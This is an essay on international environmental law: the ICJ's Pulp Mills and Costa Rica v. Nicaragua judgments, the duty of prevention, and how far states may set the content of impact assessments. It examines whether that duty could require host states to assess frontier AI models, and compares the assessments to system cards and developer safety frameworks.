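# Who decides what an AI risk assessment must contain: the Pulp Mills rule and its consequences

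## What did the Pulp Mills judgment decide, and how could it reach AI?

In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, ruled on a dispute over factories on the river between the two states. It held that a state must carry out an environmental impact assessment (EIA) when a project on its territory risks significant harm in another state. An EIA is a study of a project's likely effects on the environment, made before the project starts. The Court took this duty to be part of customary international law, the rules that bind all states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. It left the specific content of the assessment to each state's domestic law.

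The judgment bears on AI because a few states host the companies that build the most capable models, while those models affect people in every other state. If the duty to assess covers such models, a host state must ensure that someone assesses them. That state also decides, within limits, what the assessment must cover.

### The mills and the river

In 1975 Argentina and Uruguay signed the Statute of the River Uruguay, a treaty on their joint use of the river. It created a standing commission, known by its Spanish initials as CARU, and a procedure for any works that might affect navigation, the river's régime or the quality of its water. The state that plans the works first informs CARU, which has 30 days to judge whether they might cause significant damage to the other state. If CARU thinks they might, or cannot decide, the planning state must notify its neighbour and give it enough technical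 data to judge the effects itself. The neighbour then has 180 days to respond. If it objects, the two states have another 180 days to negotiate, after which either may go to the Court.

Uruguay authorised two pulp mills. The Spanish company ENCE received its initial environmental authorisation in October 2003 and gave up the site three years later. The Finnish company Botnia applied to build the Orion mill near the town of Fray Bentos. Uruguay's environmental agency held a public hearing, completed its own study and recommended approval, and the ministry granted the initial environmental authorisation three days later, in February 2005. CARU had asked Uruguay for more information on the mill in November 2004 but received none before the authorisation. Argentina received the assessment between August 2005 and January 2006, after work on the site had begun. It sued in May 2006, and the mill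 began operating in November 2007.

By thirteen votes to one, the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had breached its duties to inform CARU, notify Argentina and negotiate before allowing construction to start. Uruguay pointed out that the companies had told CARU about their plans, but the Court held that the state had to do so itself. It also held that Uruguay could build at its own risk once the negotiations failed in February 2006, so Argentina never had a veto.

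Argentina lost on pollution by eleven votes to three. It had to prove its case, and the Court rejected its argument that a precautionary approach (acting against a serious danger before science has confirmed it) shifted the burden of proof to Uruguay. The evidence was often slight. For dioxins, a group of toxic chlorine compounds, Argentina relied on one fish with elevated levels, and the Court saw no clear link to the mill. The Court refused Argentina's requests for the mill's removal and for compensation. It considered its finding of wrongdoing sufficient redress for the procedural breaches.

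### Prevention, due diligence and the duty to assess

In paragraph 101, the International Court of Justice restated a rule older and more general than the treaty. A state must "use all the means at its disposal" to keep activities on its territory, or elsewhere under its jurisdiction, from causing significant damage to the environment of another state. Lawyers call this the duty of prevention or the no-harm principle. The Court traced it to its 1949 judgment in the *Corfu Channel* case, which did not concern pollution. British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. The Court did not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known of them and had given no warning.

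Courts use due diligence as the standard of care for judging whether a state has met this duty. Argentina argued that the 1975 Statute obliged Uruguay to achieve a result, a river free of harmful pollution. Uruguay replied that it only had to act in a certain way, and the Court agreed. In paragraph 197, the Court explained that a state must adopt appropriate rules, show some vigilance in enforcing them, and exercise administrative control over public and private operators, for instance by monitoring them. Harm alone therefore does not prove a breach, because the Court assesses what the state did to prevent it. The operator was a private company, as most AI developers are, and Uruguay answered for its own supervision of that company.

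In paragraph 204, the Court derived the duty to assess in two ways. First, it interpreted the treaty's old obligation to protect the river in the light of later practice. Environmental assessment, it said, had "gained so much acceptance among States" that general international law may now require it wherever a proposed industrial activity risks a significant adverse impact across a border, in particular on a shared resource. Second, it reasoned that a state has not exercised due diligence if it plans works liable to affect the river and does not study their effects. The second argument applies more widely than the first, because it does not depend on how many states already assess a given kind of project. It rests on the idea that nobody can take proper care against a risk without first finding out about it.

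### Frontier models, system cards and safety frameworks

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Its developer trains it by running a learning program over enormous quantities of text, images and other data on thousands of specialised chips. The same model can draft a contract, look for flaws in software and answer questions about virology, so its effects are harder to study in advance than those of a pulp mill, whose discharges engineers can predict fairly well. The host state is the state under whose jurisdiction a developer builds or runs the model. Users may be anywhere, since they can reach the model over the internet or, if the developer publishes its files, download and run it themselves.

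Developers who release such a model commonly publish a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A card may record how much useful help the model gave to someone posing as a person trying to make biological weapons, how well it broke into computer systems, and what the developer did to limit such uses. It is the nearest thing AI has to an environmental impact assessment, but the resemblance is loose. Botnia submitted its assessment to an agency that could recommend refusal before construction began, whereas developers usually publish a system card at about the same time as the model, after training is over.

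A developer safety framework is a company's standing, published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. The company usually sets a threshold, a level of capability that would worry it, and chooses tests that should detect when a model reaches that level. It commits to stronger safeguards for a model that does, such as tighter security around the model's files or limits on who may use it. Some frameworks also provide for delaying a release. A system card reports on one model, often by reference to the framework's thresholds. The company writes both documents and can amend the framework.

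### Whether the duty extends to AI

*Pulp Mills* referred to industrial activity, but the International Court of Justice (2015) later explained that "the underlying principle applies generally to proposed activities" that may have a significant adverse impact across a border. It said this in paragraph 104 of its judgment on Costa Rica's complaint about Nicaragua's dredging in the San Juan River. This largely answers a developer who argues that training a model is not industrial activity. Training and releasing a frontier model is a proposed activity in any ordinary sense, because a company plans it, pays for it and carries it out on identifiable premises. But the same paragraph refers to "transboundary environmental harm" and the environment of another state, so the Court did not widen the range of harms along with the range of activities.

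The International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) is a broader text, a set of draft articles by the jurists whom the United Nations General Assembly charges with codifying international law. The Commission declined to list the activities covered, partly because fast-moving technology would soon make any list out of date. It expressly included dangers that are unlikely to materialise but would be grave if they did, and people who worry about catastrophic AI risk describe that risk in much the same way. It also noted that many treaties, including those on nuclear accidents and space objects, already protect persons and property as well as the environment. However, Article 1 limits the articles to activities that may cause harm "through their physical consequences". The articles are also not binding. The United Nations records that the General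 Assembly took note of them, and they had led to no treaty by July 2015, according to the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, a page that tracks the project.

How much the physical limit matters depends on the harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) collects examples of AI harm across borders, though it focuses on compensation and private liability, not the duties of states. In one, an Australian mayor considered suing the American company OpenAI because its chatbot had falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal. Neither the Court's environmental wording nor the Commission's physical wording covers an injury to reputation. In another, a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American model, and the chatbot gives patients bad advice. The injury there could be bodily, but a local firm stands between the model's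 maker and the patient, and Tran calls the foreign maker's responsibility "legally unsettled". The most serious examples are cyberattacks and military systems that start or escalate a conflict. An AI-driven attack that cut power to another country's hospitals would have physical consequences by any reading, even though the activity that caused them was computation.

Without relying on the environmental cases, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it could destroy humanity. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the AI researchers asked thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They then invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off preventive measures when delay could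 cause irreversible harm. In their view, this is a general principle of international law that now covers any existential risk to humanity. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which obliges states to protect people from threats to life as well as to refrain from killing them. They conclude that states must act against the danger now.

Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no scientific consensus on the probability of extinction, that most experts who warn of it do not call it likely, and that lawyers still dispute the exact contours of the precautionary principle. The Court said in *Pulp Mills* only that precaution may help to interpret a treaty, which falls well short of a free-standing duty to regulate a technology. Human rights treaties also chiefly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction, whereas a state owes the duty of prevention to its neighbours.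 So the argument of Druzin and colleagues, if it succeeds, gives a host state a reason to regulate frontier models, but it does not show that the customary duty to assess a project for harm abroad applies to those models.

A government would have good arguments against that duty. In 2010 the Court relied on a practice of environmental assessment that states had already widely accepted, and no such practice exists for AI. Druzin and colleagues themselves describe existing regulation as piecemeal and aimed at matters like privacy and consumer safety. They also note that the first binding treaty on AI, adopted by the Council of Europe in 2024, does not specifically address extinction. Later statutes on AI would help to build a custom only if states passed them in the belief that international law required it. The government could add that effluent flows downstream by itself, while most of the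 harm that people fear from a model requires a user to misuse it, and that user may live in the state that suffers the harm. Its best argument is probably that the extension would be hard to limit. If a state must prevent every significant harm that information from its territory does abroad, the duty also covers newspapers, banks and ordinary software, and states have never agreed to that.

The last point seems right for harms like the mayor's but much less persuasive for physical ones. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court held Albania responsible for harm to ships and sailors from mines it did not find Albania had laid, so a state that knew of a danger can sometimes be responsible even when someone else contributed to the harm. Knowledge is harder to establish for AI because a host state may know only in general terms that a model could help an attacker, although a developer's published test results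 would make it difficult to plead ignorance. Limiting the duty to physical harm also keeps it from covering newspapers. On this narrower reading, the duty covers frontier models to the extent that they create a risk of significant physical harm to people, property or the environment in other states, and due diligence calls for some assessment of that risk.

No court has applied the duty of prevention to AI, so even the narrow reading is an argument from older cases, not settled law. The argument is reasonably strong where the feared harm is an attack on infrastructure or the release of a pathogen, but weak for defamation, disinformation or economic loss.

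## What did the Court leave to domestic law, and how did it check the result?

In paragraph 205 of *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice found that neither the river treaty nor general international law specifies the scope and content of an environmental impact assessment. Each state therefore determines the "specific content" itself. The Court attached conditions to that freedom and then reviewed Uruguay's assessment, leniently on almost every point. If the duty to assess covers frontier AI models, a foreign government challenging a host state's assessment of a model would start from this precedent, so both the conditions and the leniency matter to the host state.

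Argentina had argued for more, saying that Uruguay should have taken account of all the mill's potential impacts. It relied on the Espoo Convention (1991), a treaty on cross-border assessments negotiated under the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, and on guidelines from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). Uruguay replied that the content of an assessment is a national matter, at least when the project is not a joint one between states. In its view, international law required an assessment only of potential harm to people, property and the environment in other states, and not of remote or purely speculative risks.

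Uruguay based this position on state practice and on the articles that the International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Article 7, reprinted unofficially in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), requires a state to base any authorisation on an assessment of the possible transboundary harm. It states the subject of the assessment but does not list its contents. Paragraph 205 has much the same structure, so the Court's answer came closer to Uruguay's position than to Argentina's. However, the Court did not adopt Uruguay's exclusion of speculative risks, which leaves the point open for AI, where sceptics call the gravest predicted harms speculative.

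### Paragraph 205, clause by clause

A state may set the content of the assessment in its legislation or in the authorisation process for the particular project, so it needs no general statute on assessments. Uruguay had one, a decree of 1994, and its environmental agency DINAMA also asked the companies for more information until it was satisfied. Another state could do all of this in the conditions of a single permit. But the Court's wording seems to assume that a state will use either legislation or authorisation. A state that has no law requiring an assessment of a dangerous activity, and requires no permit from the operator, has not used its discretion at all. Lawyers call a rule that refers a question to domestic law a renvoi, and the parties to later litigation disputed how much this one leaves to domestic law.

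When a state decides what an assessment must contain, it must have regard to the nature and magnitude of the project and its likely adverse impact on the environment. These criteria come from international law, so a state cannot remove them by legislation. But they are loose, because "having regard" to something means considering it, and the International Court of Justice did not say how much more detail a large or dangerous project needs. The Court examined only Argentina's specific complaints and did not ask in general terms whether Uruguay's requirements suited a mill of this size.

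The state must also have regard to the need for due diligence in conducting the assessment. The Court treated this as a test it could apply itself, although the wording presents it as one more factor to consider when fixing the content. Four paragraphs later, it asked whether Uruguay had "failed to exercise due diligence in conducting" its assessment. This clause is probably the most useful one for a foreign government challenging an assessment, because it covers how the work was done, whatever domestic law prescribed, and compliance with domestic law is not a complete defence. The Court had already rejected a defence of that kind on notification, recalling the customary rule that a state may not invoke its internal law to justify its failure to perform a treaty.

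Paragraph 205 adds two requirements without reference to domestic law. First, the assessment must come before the "implementation" of the project. The river treaty set an earlier deadline, because Uruguay had to notify Argentina of the assessment before deciding whether the mill was environmentally viable. For a frontier model, implementation could mean the start of training or the release. If it means the start of training, a system card published with the model comes too late. The judgment gives this reading some support, because the Court counted preparatory work such as the mill's foundations as part of construction. But the Court was applying the treaty's duty to negotiate there, and a mill's foundations are much easier to identify than the beginning of an AI project.

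Second, someone must monitor the project's effects continuously once operations start and, where necessary, throughout its life. The Court later placed this duty on Uruguay specifically, along with a duty to ensure that Botnia complied with Uruguayan regulations and the river commission's standards. The International Law Commission's articles go a little further, requiring the state to take appropriate action if an operator breaks the terms of its authorisation and, where necessary, to terminate the authorisation, according to the text from the Centre for International Law.

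### Why the UNEP guidelines counted

The Court set aside the Espoo Convention in one sentence because neither Argentina nor Uruguay was a party to it. The UNEP guidelines posed a harder question. A group of government experts drew them up in Geneva in January 1987 (UNEP, *Rapport du groupe de travail sur sa deuxième session*, 1987), and UNEP's Governing Council adopted them later that year. They are not binding, but they entered the case because of Article 41(a) of the river treaty.

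Under that article, each party undertook to prevent pollution through appropriate rules and measures. These had to conform to applicable international agreements and, where relevant, be "in keeping" with the advice of international technical bodies. Argentina argued that this was a referral clause that brought whole treaties into the river treaty, including conventions on biodiversity, wetlands and persistent organic pollutants, so that the Court could rule on breaches of them. The Court disagreed, partly because the published English translation was incomplete. The authentic Spanish text obliges the parties both to prescribe rules and to adopt appropriate measures, but the English version omitted the second obligation. In Spanish, the clause concerns how each state regulates and does not import outside obligations.

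The Court then held that domestic rules must comply with agreements, which are binding. Each party must also take guidelines into account, though they are not binding, so that its rules are compatible with them. UNEP's text was a set of guidelines, so Uruguay had to take it into account when it made its own rules on assessment.

Article 41(a) binds two states in respect of one river, and a state relying on custom alone would have no such clause to invoke. If a state complained about a foreign AI model and cited an international body's guidelines, it would first need either a treaty requiring the host state to take those guidelines into account or an argument that due diligence itself requires this. *Pulp Mills* offers a little support for the second. The Court said that the reference to technical bodies "further reinforced" an existing duty of due diligence, which suggests that the reference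 and the duty are aligned, but it did not say that the duty alone would have made the guidelines relevant.

### The eight minimum contents

The Court gave another reason for leaving the content to each state. It said that the UNEP guidelines provide only that the detail of an assessment should match the likely environmental significance of the effects, which is Principle 5, and that they give no indication of its "minimum core components". Principle 4 of UNEP's *Goals and Principles of Environmental Impact Assessment* (1987) is a list of exactly that. It asks for eight items "at a minimum":

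- (a) an account of what the developer plans to do;
- (b) an account of the surroundings that the project may affect, detailed enough for a reader to identify and judge the effects;
- (c) the practical alternatives, "as appropriate";
- (d) the probable and possible effects of the project and of each alternative, over the short and the long term, with indirect and cumulative effects counted as well as direct ones;
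- (e) the ways to reduce the harm, and an evaluation of them;
- (f) what the assessors do not know or cannot be sure of;
- (g) whether the project or an alternative would probably affect another state, or an area outside every state's jurisdiction;
- (h) a short summary for readers without technical training.

The Court knew of the list, because it quoted Principle 4(c), including the words "at a minimum", when it discussed alternative sites for the mill in paragraph 210. That quotation contradicts paragraph 205, which describes the guidelines incorrectly.

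The eight items in the guidelines are only headings, but the headings of a document are its core components in the ordinary sense of the phrase. They therefore contradict the Court's statement that the guidelines give no indication of an assessment's minimum core components. Item (d) does not settle which pollutants to measure or how to model a river, and item (c) applies only "as appropriate", but the other seven items carry no such qualification. The word "should" in the guidelines does not support the Court's statement either, because the Court had already dealt separately with their lack of binding force.

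The mistake probably does not change the result. The Court's main ground was that general international law does not prescribe what an assessment must contain, and a non-binding list does not alter that. But the river treaty required Uruguay to take the list into account, and a court that acknowledged all eight items could have checked the mill's assessment against each of them, whereas the Court checked it against one. Anyone who cites paragraph 205 as proof that no international text sets minimum contents repeats the error. Items (f) and (g) would also be the most useful to a state worried about a foreign AI model, because they call for assessors to state openly what they do not know and who abroad may be harmed.

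### Sites, river models and consultation

Argentina's first complaint about the content was that the assessment had not analysed alternative sites. Argentina argued that Fray Bentos was a poor choice because the river sometimes flows backwards there, pollutants settle, and the largest town on the river is close by. Uruguay answered that the large volume of water would dilute the effluent and that Botnia had considered other sites.

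The International Court of Justice was "not convinced" by the claim that nobody had assessed alternative sites for the mill. It relied on a September 2006 study that was commissioned by the International Finance Corporation (IFC), a lender to the project, and appeared more than a year after Uruguay had authorised the mill. The study showed that Botnia had evaluated four sites in 2003 and ruled out all but Fray Bentos. La Paloma had little fresh water and was an important habitat for birds. Nueva Palmira was too close to homes and to recreational and cultural areas. At Paso de los Toros, the river ran too low in the dry season, other users might compete for the water, and the infrastructure was lacking. The Court checked that a comparison had taken place before the choice, but it did not ask how thorough the comparison was.

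On the separate question of whether Fray Bentos could safely receive the effluent, the two sides had modelled the river differently. Argentina used a three-dimensional model with about a year of sonar readings of the current at ten depths. Botnia had based its assessment on a two-dimensional model, which cannot show how the flow varies with depth. EcoMetrix, the consultancy that prepared the IFC's study, used both kinds. The Court saw "no need" to examine which was scientifically better. Both sides agreed that the river's flow often reversed or stagnated near the mill and disagreed only about what this meant for the discharges.

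The Court avoided resolving that disagreement by relying on a presumption. CARU, the joint river commission, had set water quality standards, and the Court presumed that it "must have taken into account" the river's capacity to absorb pollution, including near Fray Bentos. Neither side had argued that the standards were inadequate. So the Court could not find a breach on this ground unless Argentina showed that the mill's discharges had exceeded them. If the standards did prove inadequate, the parties should review them together. This reasoning is sensible where a joint body has set limits for the stretch of water in dispute. Without such a body, the Court would have had to decide whether the cruder model was good enough, and no international commission has set comparable limits for the effects of AI models.

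Raúl Vinuesa, the judge whom Argentina appointed for the case, objected to the majority's approach to the site. He began his reasons by arguing that Uruguay breached its substantive duties as soon as it authorised mills in a sensitive and vulnerable place, before any effluent reached the river (Vinuesa (2010), *Dissenting opinion Judge ad hoc Vinuesa*). The majority had concentrated on the mill's record after it opened, which made the quality of the earlier assessment less important if the mill proved clean enough.

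Both governments agreed that an assessment should include consulting the people whom the project may affect, but they disagreed about whether international law requires it. Argentina cited the Espoo Convention, Article 13 of the Commission's articles and Principles 7 and 8 of the UNEP guidelines. The Court held in one sentence that no duty to consult arose from any of these, without discussing them individually. Principle 7 does provide that members of the public and interested groups should have an opportunity to comment before a decision, and UNEP did not limit it to people on one side of a border.

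The Court found in any case that Uruguay had consulted people. Uruguay had held meetings in December 2003 and May 2004 with Argentine organisations present, and a public hearing in Fray Bentos in December 2004, where residents of both countries submitted 138 documents with questions or concerns. The Court also counted more than 80 interviews that a non-profit organisation conducted for the IFC from June to November 2005, after Uruguay had granted the initial authorisation. The finding that Uruguay had consulted people was therefore generous, although the hearing alone would probably have supported it. The legal ruling has a more lasting effect, because it allows a state to leave foreigners out of the process unless another rule requires including them.

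### The industry standard and the limit of 6 mg/L

Argentina also argued that Uruguay should have made Botnia use the best available techniques (BAT), the most effective practicable methods of limiting pollution in an industry. It wanted a third stage of effluent treatment to remove phosphorus and other nutrients, and an empty basin to catch spills. Uruguay replied that a third stage was feasible but would use more energy and chemicals, raise carbon emissions and produce more sludge.

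The International Court of Justice held that due diligence entails "careful consideration" of the technology that a plant will use, particularly in an industry that handles harmful substances. For the content of that standard, it relied on the European Commission's December 2001 reference document on best available techniques in the pulp and paper industry. Neither Argentina nor Uruguay belongs to the European Union, but both had referred to the document as the industry standard, and Uruguay had written it into Botnia's permit. The Court had rejected Argentina's referral-clause argument, and with it the claim that treaties required best available techniques, so the document served as a factual standard that neither side disputed. This is the nearest the judgment comes to an outside benchmark for judging whether an assessment or a safeguard is adequate. The judgment does not indicate what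 the Court would have done if Uruguay had rejected the document.

The mill used a chlorine-light bleaching process and two stages of wastewater treatment, and the Court found no evidence that its discharges per tonne of pulp fell short of best available techniques (BAT). The Court made no separate finding on whether due diligence required the third stage.

The Court then compared the effluent with Uruguay's regulations and the mill's permit, because CARU had set no limits for most of the substances in dispute. Nitrogen, nitrates and AOX had each exceeded the limit on one day. AOX (adsorbable organic halogens) measures chlorinated organic compounds, which can include persistent pollutants. On 9 January 2008, two months after the mill opened, AOX reached 13 milligrams per litre against a limit of 6. The Court noted that the permit allowed averaging over a year and, without convincing evidence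 of a more lasting problem, it could not find a breach.

A single reading at the start of operations is weak evidence, and the Court's caution about it seems right. The origin of the limit deserves more attention. The figure of 6 first appeared in the environmental impact assessment and the ministry then prescribed it, so the Court judged the mill by a number that came from the mill's own approval process. If a developer's assessment likewise supplies the thresholds for judging its model, errors in the assessment carry over into the review, so it matters who writes the assessment.

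The Court relied on domestic law even to judge the state of the river. Neither CARU nor Argentina had a standard for phosphorus, so the Court applied Uruguay's. Phosphorus in the river already exceeded Uruguay's water-quality limit before the mill opened. DINAMA had warned in 2005 that the mill's nitrogen and phosphorus would roughly equal that in the untreated sewage of a city of 65,000 people, and that it was inappropriate to authorise anything that worsened a critical measure. It recommended approval on condition that Botnia compensate for the increase. The mill ultimately contributed about 15 of the 19,000 tonnes of phosphorus that entered the river each year. The Court called this insignificant, took account of an agreement to treat the sewage of Fray Bentos, and found no violation, even though Uruguay's own assessment had openly acknowledged the problem.

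### Proof, access and experts

Although Argentina carried the burden of proof, the Court said that a respondent should co-operate by providing the evidence it has, but attached no consequence to a failure to do so. Argentina complained that Uruguay had much greater, perhaps exclusive, access to the facts about the effluent. The Court answered that Argentina had generated plenty of data itself and could consult the material Uruguay had produced. Argentine scientists had sampled the water from November 2007 to April 2009, at sites on their own side of the river from 10 kilometres upstream of the mill to about 16 kilometres downstream.

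That answer suits a river better than AI. A foreign government can question a publicly available model and record its replies, but it cannot see the developer's internal tests or unreleased versions, and it usually cannot tell which user prompted the model to do what. Unless the host state demanded this information and passed it on, a foreign government would find it very hard to meet the burden of proof that Argentina failed to meet.

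Each side also brought its own experts. Some of them addressed the Court as counsel, so the other side could not question them. The Court said it would have preferred them to testify as witnesses. Uruguay argued that the IFC's experts deserved "special weight" because an international organisation had engaged them. Argentina wanted the Court to also consider the care, completeness and accuracy of each report. The Court declined to rule on the experts' independence in general and said it would weigh the data rather than the conflicting interpretations of it.

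The Court could reject some claims without an expert's help. Argentina alleged that the mill had driven dissolved oxygen, which fish need, down to 3.8 milligrams per litre, below CARU's minimum of 5.6. Uruguay replied that the figures measured the water's demand for oxygen, a different quantity. The Court compared the two countries' measurements and found that both were above the minimum, upstream and downstream. It also noted that Argentina's own report described the river's readings as normal.

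The method is less convincing when the parties dispute cause and effect. After an algal bloom on 4 February 2009, Argentina blamed the mill's nutrients and produced satellite images. Uruguay blamed sewage from the crowds at a carnival in a nearby Argentine town. The Court found only that Argentina had not established its case.

Al-Khasawneh and Simma (2010), in *Joint dissenting opinion Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma*, thought that the Court could not reach such conclusions unaided. They agreed that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties. They dissented on pollution but did not find that the mill had polluted the river, because they thought nobody could tell from evidence the Court had handled this way. They wrote that a court cannot judge whether a two-dimensional river model is adequate, or trace the causes of an algal bloom, without experts. In their view, the majority had used the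 burden of proof to make Argentina substantiate claims that the judges themselves could not fully understand.

Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma described two remedies the Court already had. Under its Rules, it could have called on the parties to produce further evidence or experts, whom the other side and the judges could then question. Under Article 50 of its Statute, it could have appointed its own experts at any stage, and both parties would have had the right to comment on their reports. It had done this in *Corfu Channel*, where three naval experts examined whether Albania could have seen the minelaying from its coast. World Trade Organization panels, which decide trade disputes that often depend on health science, usually appoint three to six experts and hold a meeting where the parties can respond to them. The two judges also rejected the practice of consulting unnamed experts in private,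 because the parties would never learn what advice the Court had received.

Yusuf (2010), in *Pulp Mills (Decl. Yusuf)*, made a similar criticism of the Court's reluctance to use Article 50, although he voted with the majority on both main findings. In an earlier case brought by Nicaragua, the Court had cited practical difficulties as its reason for not sending experts, but he saw no such difficulties on the River Uruguay.

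The majority could reply that experts would have changed little, since Argentina's case failed mainly because the measured discharges stayed within agreed limits. That answer is fair for oxygen but weaker for the algae. It would be weaker still for a frontier model, because judges would have no agreed limits to rely on and would have to decide whether a set of tests could have detected a dangerous capability. The two judges who wrote the joint dissent also objected to the timing of the Court's review. They read Article 12 of the river treaty as bringing the Court in before construction, to judge a project's risks while the parties could still change it, whereas the majority looked mainly at whether harm had occurred. If judges review an assessment only after the event, a careless one passes whenever no harm follows, and for a catastrophic risk the review would come too late.

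The Court has since changed somewhat how it handles scientific evidence. In a thesis on its use of experts, Lima finds that the Court and the parties continually refined their procedures between 2006 and 2016, and contrasts *Pulp Mills* with the 2014 *Whaling* judgment. Völkerrechtsblog's *On the Science Coloured Glasses of the ICJ* goes further, contrasting the majority's avoidance of science in 2010 with the Court's heavy use of it in its advisory opinion on climate change. An advisory opinion involves no losing party and no disputed test results, so it is a limited guide to how the Court would treat a contested assessment. Still, a host state would be unwise to assume that judges will decline to examine the technical quality of its work, as they did with the river models.

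## Have later rulings and treaties reduced that discretion?

Later rulings have reduced states' discretion, mostly over whether and when an assessment is required. International courts now decide for themselves whether a project was risky enough to need an assessment and whether the state made one in time. They have also begun to name effects that an assessment must cover. But judges repeated in 2015 and 2024 that each state determines the specific content. Binding lists of contents exist only in treaties, which apply only to the states that join them.

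### The road beside the San Juan River

The San Juan River forms part of the border between Nicaragua and Costa Rica, and its waters belong to Nicaragua. In November 2010 Costa Rica sued Nicaragua, partly over its dredging of the river. A year later Nicaragua sued over a road Costa Rica was building along the bank. The International Court of Justice decided both cases in one judgment, *Construction of a Road in Costa Rica along the San Juan River* (2015). Both projects were public works, unlike the company-owned mill in *Pulp Mills*.

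Paragraph 104 of the judgment sets out the duty in steps. Before a state starts an activity that could harm a neighbour's environment, it must find out whether there is a risk of significant harm across the border. If there is, it must carry out an EIA. If the EIA confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult the neighbour in good faith, where that is necessary to decide how to prevent or reduce the harm. The content of the EIA depends on "the specific circumstances of each case". The Court then quoted paragraph 205 of *Pulp Mills*.

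The preliminary check for risk was not at issue in *Pulp Mills*, where both sides accepted that the mill needed an assessment. Counsel for Costa Rica told the Court that officials had made such a check and found no significant risk, because the works were modest and the river already carried a lot of sediment. Costa Rica produced no evidence of the check, so the judges evaluated the risk themselves, as it stood at the end of 2010. The road was nearly 160 kilometres long and followed the river for 108 of them. About half of that stretch lay within 100 metres of the bank, and parts came within 5 metres. Almost a quarter of the route crossed land that had been forest, which made erosion more likely, and there were protected wetlands in both countries. The judges concluded, without deferring to Costa Rica's view, that the road carried a risk of significant harm to Nicaragua.

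Costa Rica also pleaded an emergency. Nicaragua had occupied a disputed area near the river's mouth, and Costa Rica wanted the road so it could reach its police posts and, if fighting broke out, evacuate the area. It argued that an emergency lifted the duty to assess, either because international law has its own exemption or because it refers the question to domestic law (renvoi). The International Court of Justice rejected the renvoi argument. It held that the reference to domestic law in paragraph 205 does not cover whether a state should make an assessment at all, so an exemption in Costa Rican law could not affect the international duty.

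The judges were also not persuaded that there was an emergency. The road would take years to finish and reached only part of the area, and the government had proclaimed the emergency in February 2011, after work had begun. The Court therefore did not decide whether international law has an emergency exemption. A host state that excused frontier AI models from assessment on national security grounds could not rely on its own statute and would have to argue that international law allows an emergency exemption.

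Costa Rica eventually produced a management plan in April 2012, a diagnostic assessment in November 2013 and a follow-up study in January 2015. These came too late, and they measured the damage the road had already done and suggested ways to limit it without evaluating the risk of future harm. The Court insisted on an earlier study so that it could shape the project's design and execution. For a frontier model, that reasoning favours an assessment before training, because a company that discovers a dangerous capability afterwards can restrict the release more easily than it can remove the capability.

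Costa Rica breached its duty to carry out an assessment even though Nicaragua proved no significant harm. Experts put the road's share of the river's sediment at 2 per cent at most. The Court declared the breach and awarded nothing more, so a state that skips an assessment and happens to cause no significant harm faces little consequence.

### The disagreement over the renvoi

Three judges disagreed in separate opinions about how the new judgment affects *Pulp Mills*. Donoghue (2015), in *Separate opinion of Judge Donoghue*, wrote that it "makes clear" that paragraph 205 creates no renvoi (referral) to national law on the content or procedures of an assessment. On her reading, states may assess in different ways as long as they exercise due diligence. Bhandari (2015), in *Separate opinion of Judge Bhandari*, found a renvoi on both content and procedure. Because international law gives little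 other guidance, he thought one could plausibly argue that no binding minimum exists, which he regretted. Dugard (2015), in *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard*, wrote that paragraph 205 is not simply a renvoi. He left the responsible authority, format, time frame and procedures to domestic law, but he thought that some matters are inherent in an assessment and that a document without them is not one.

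On the text alone, Bhandari's reading is stronger than Donoghue's. The majority quoted paragraph 205 with approval twice and still spoke of its "reference to domestic law", denying only that the reference lets domestic law decide whether an assessment is required. If the majority had also meant to end the reference for an assessment's content, it would very likely have said so. But a reference to domestic law can be conditional, and all three judges accepted the conditions in paragraph 205, including due diligence. Their actual disagreement was over whether anything beyond those conditions binds a state.

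Donoghue doubted that state practice supports a separate rule requiring assessments. She thought that due diligence was enough, and that it governs every phase of a project, from planning to monitoring. In her view, a state that took a risk of significant harm without first assessing it would be "hard pressed to explain" its decision. This approach would help a government complaining about a foreign AI model, since states have no settled practice of assessing such models. However, she set aside ultrahazardous activities and private activities not attributable to the state, and a frontier model could be both, though she added that much of her reasoning would apply to a state that authorises a risky activity.

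She also thought a state may have to contact its neighbour sooner than paragraph 104 suggests. Only Nicaragua could sample the San Juan River or let others sample it, and she found it hard to see how Costa Rica could have assessed the road's effects on the water without Nicaragua's help. The same problem arises with an AI model that might help attackers, because a host state does not know how well another country's hospitals or power grid would withstand an attack unless that country tells it.

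Dugard supported his view with a list of rules that, he argued, the judgment recognises as inherent in an assessment. Nearly all of them concern timing, proof or the level of risk that triggers the duty. Only the due diligence requirement concerns the content of the assessment, so the list only partly supports his view. He had better support in the International Law Commission's commentary on its 2001 articles, according to which an assessment should evaluate possible harm across the border, including harm to persons and property in other states. That minimum is small but hard to dispute, since a study that ignores foreign harm does not assess the risk that gave rise to the duty.

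Bhandari tried to fill the gap by proposing a minimum based on the eight items in Principle 4 of the UNEP guidelines, and he recommended the longer list in the Espoo Convention as a standard for states to strive toward. He wanted automatic assessment for certain industries near a border and a high burden of proof on any state that pleads an emergency. He also held the host state responsible for ensuring that private projects are assessed. But he offered his minimum for cases "where there is no domestic legislation that guides an EIA", so a state with a weak statute might escape it. His call for a worldwide convention to adopt these standards suggests that he did not think customary law already contained them.

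### The dredging study and the use of hindsight

Nicaragua had studied its dredging programme in 2006. The majority described this as a study of the effects on Nicaragua's own environment, which also stated that the dredging would not significantly reduce the flow of the Colorado River, a branch that runs through Costa Rica. The Court did not have to decide whether such a study was adequate because, after examining the evidence of both sides' experts, it found that the programme had posed no risk of significant harm to Costa Rica. Nicaragua therefore did not have to carry out an EIA or notify or consult anyone.

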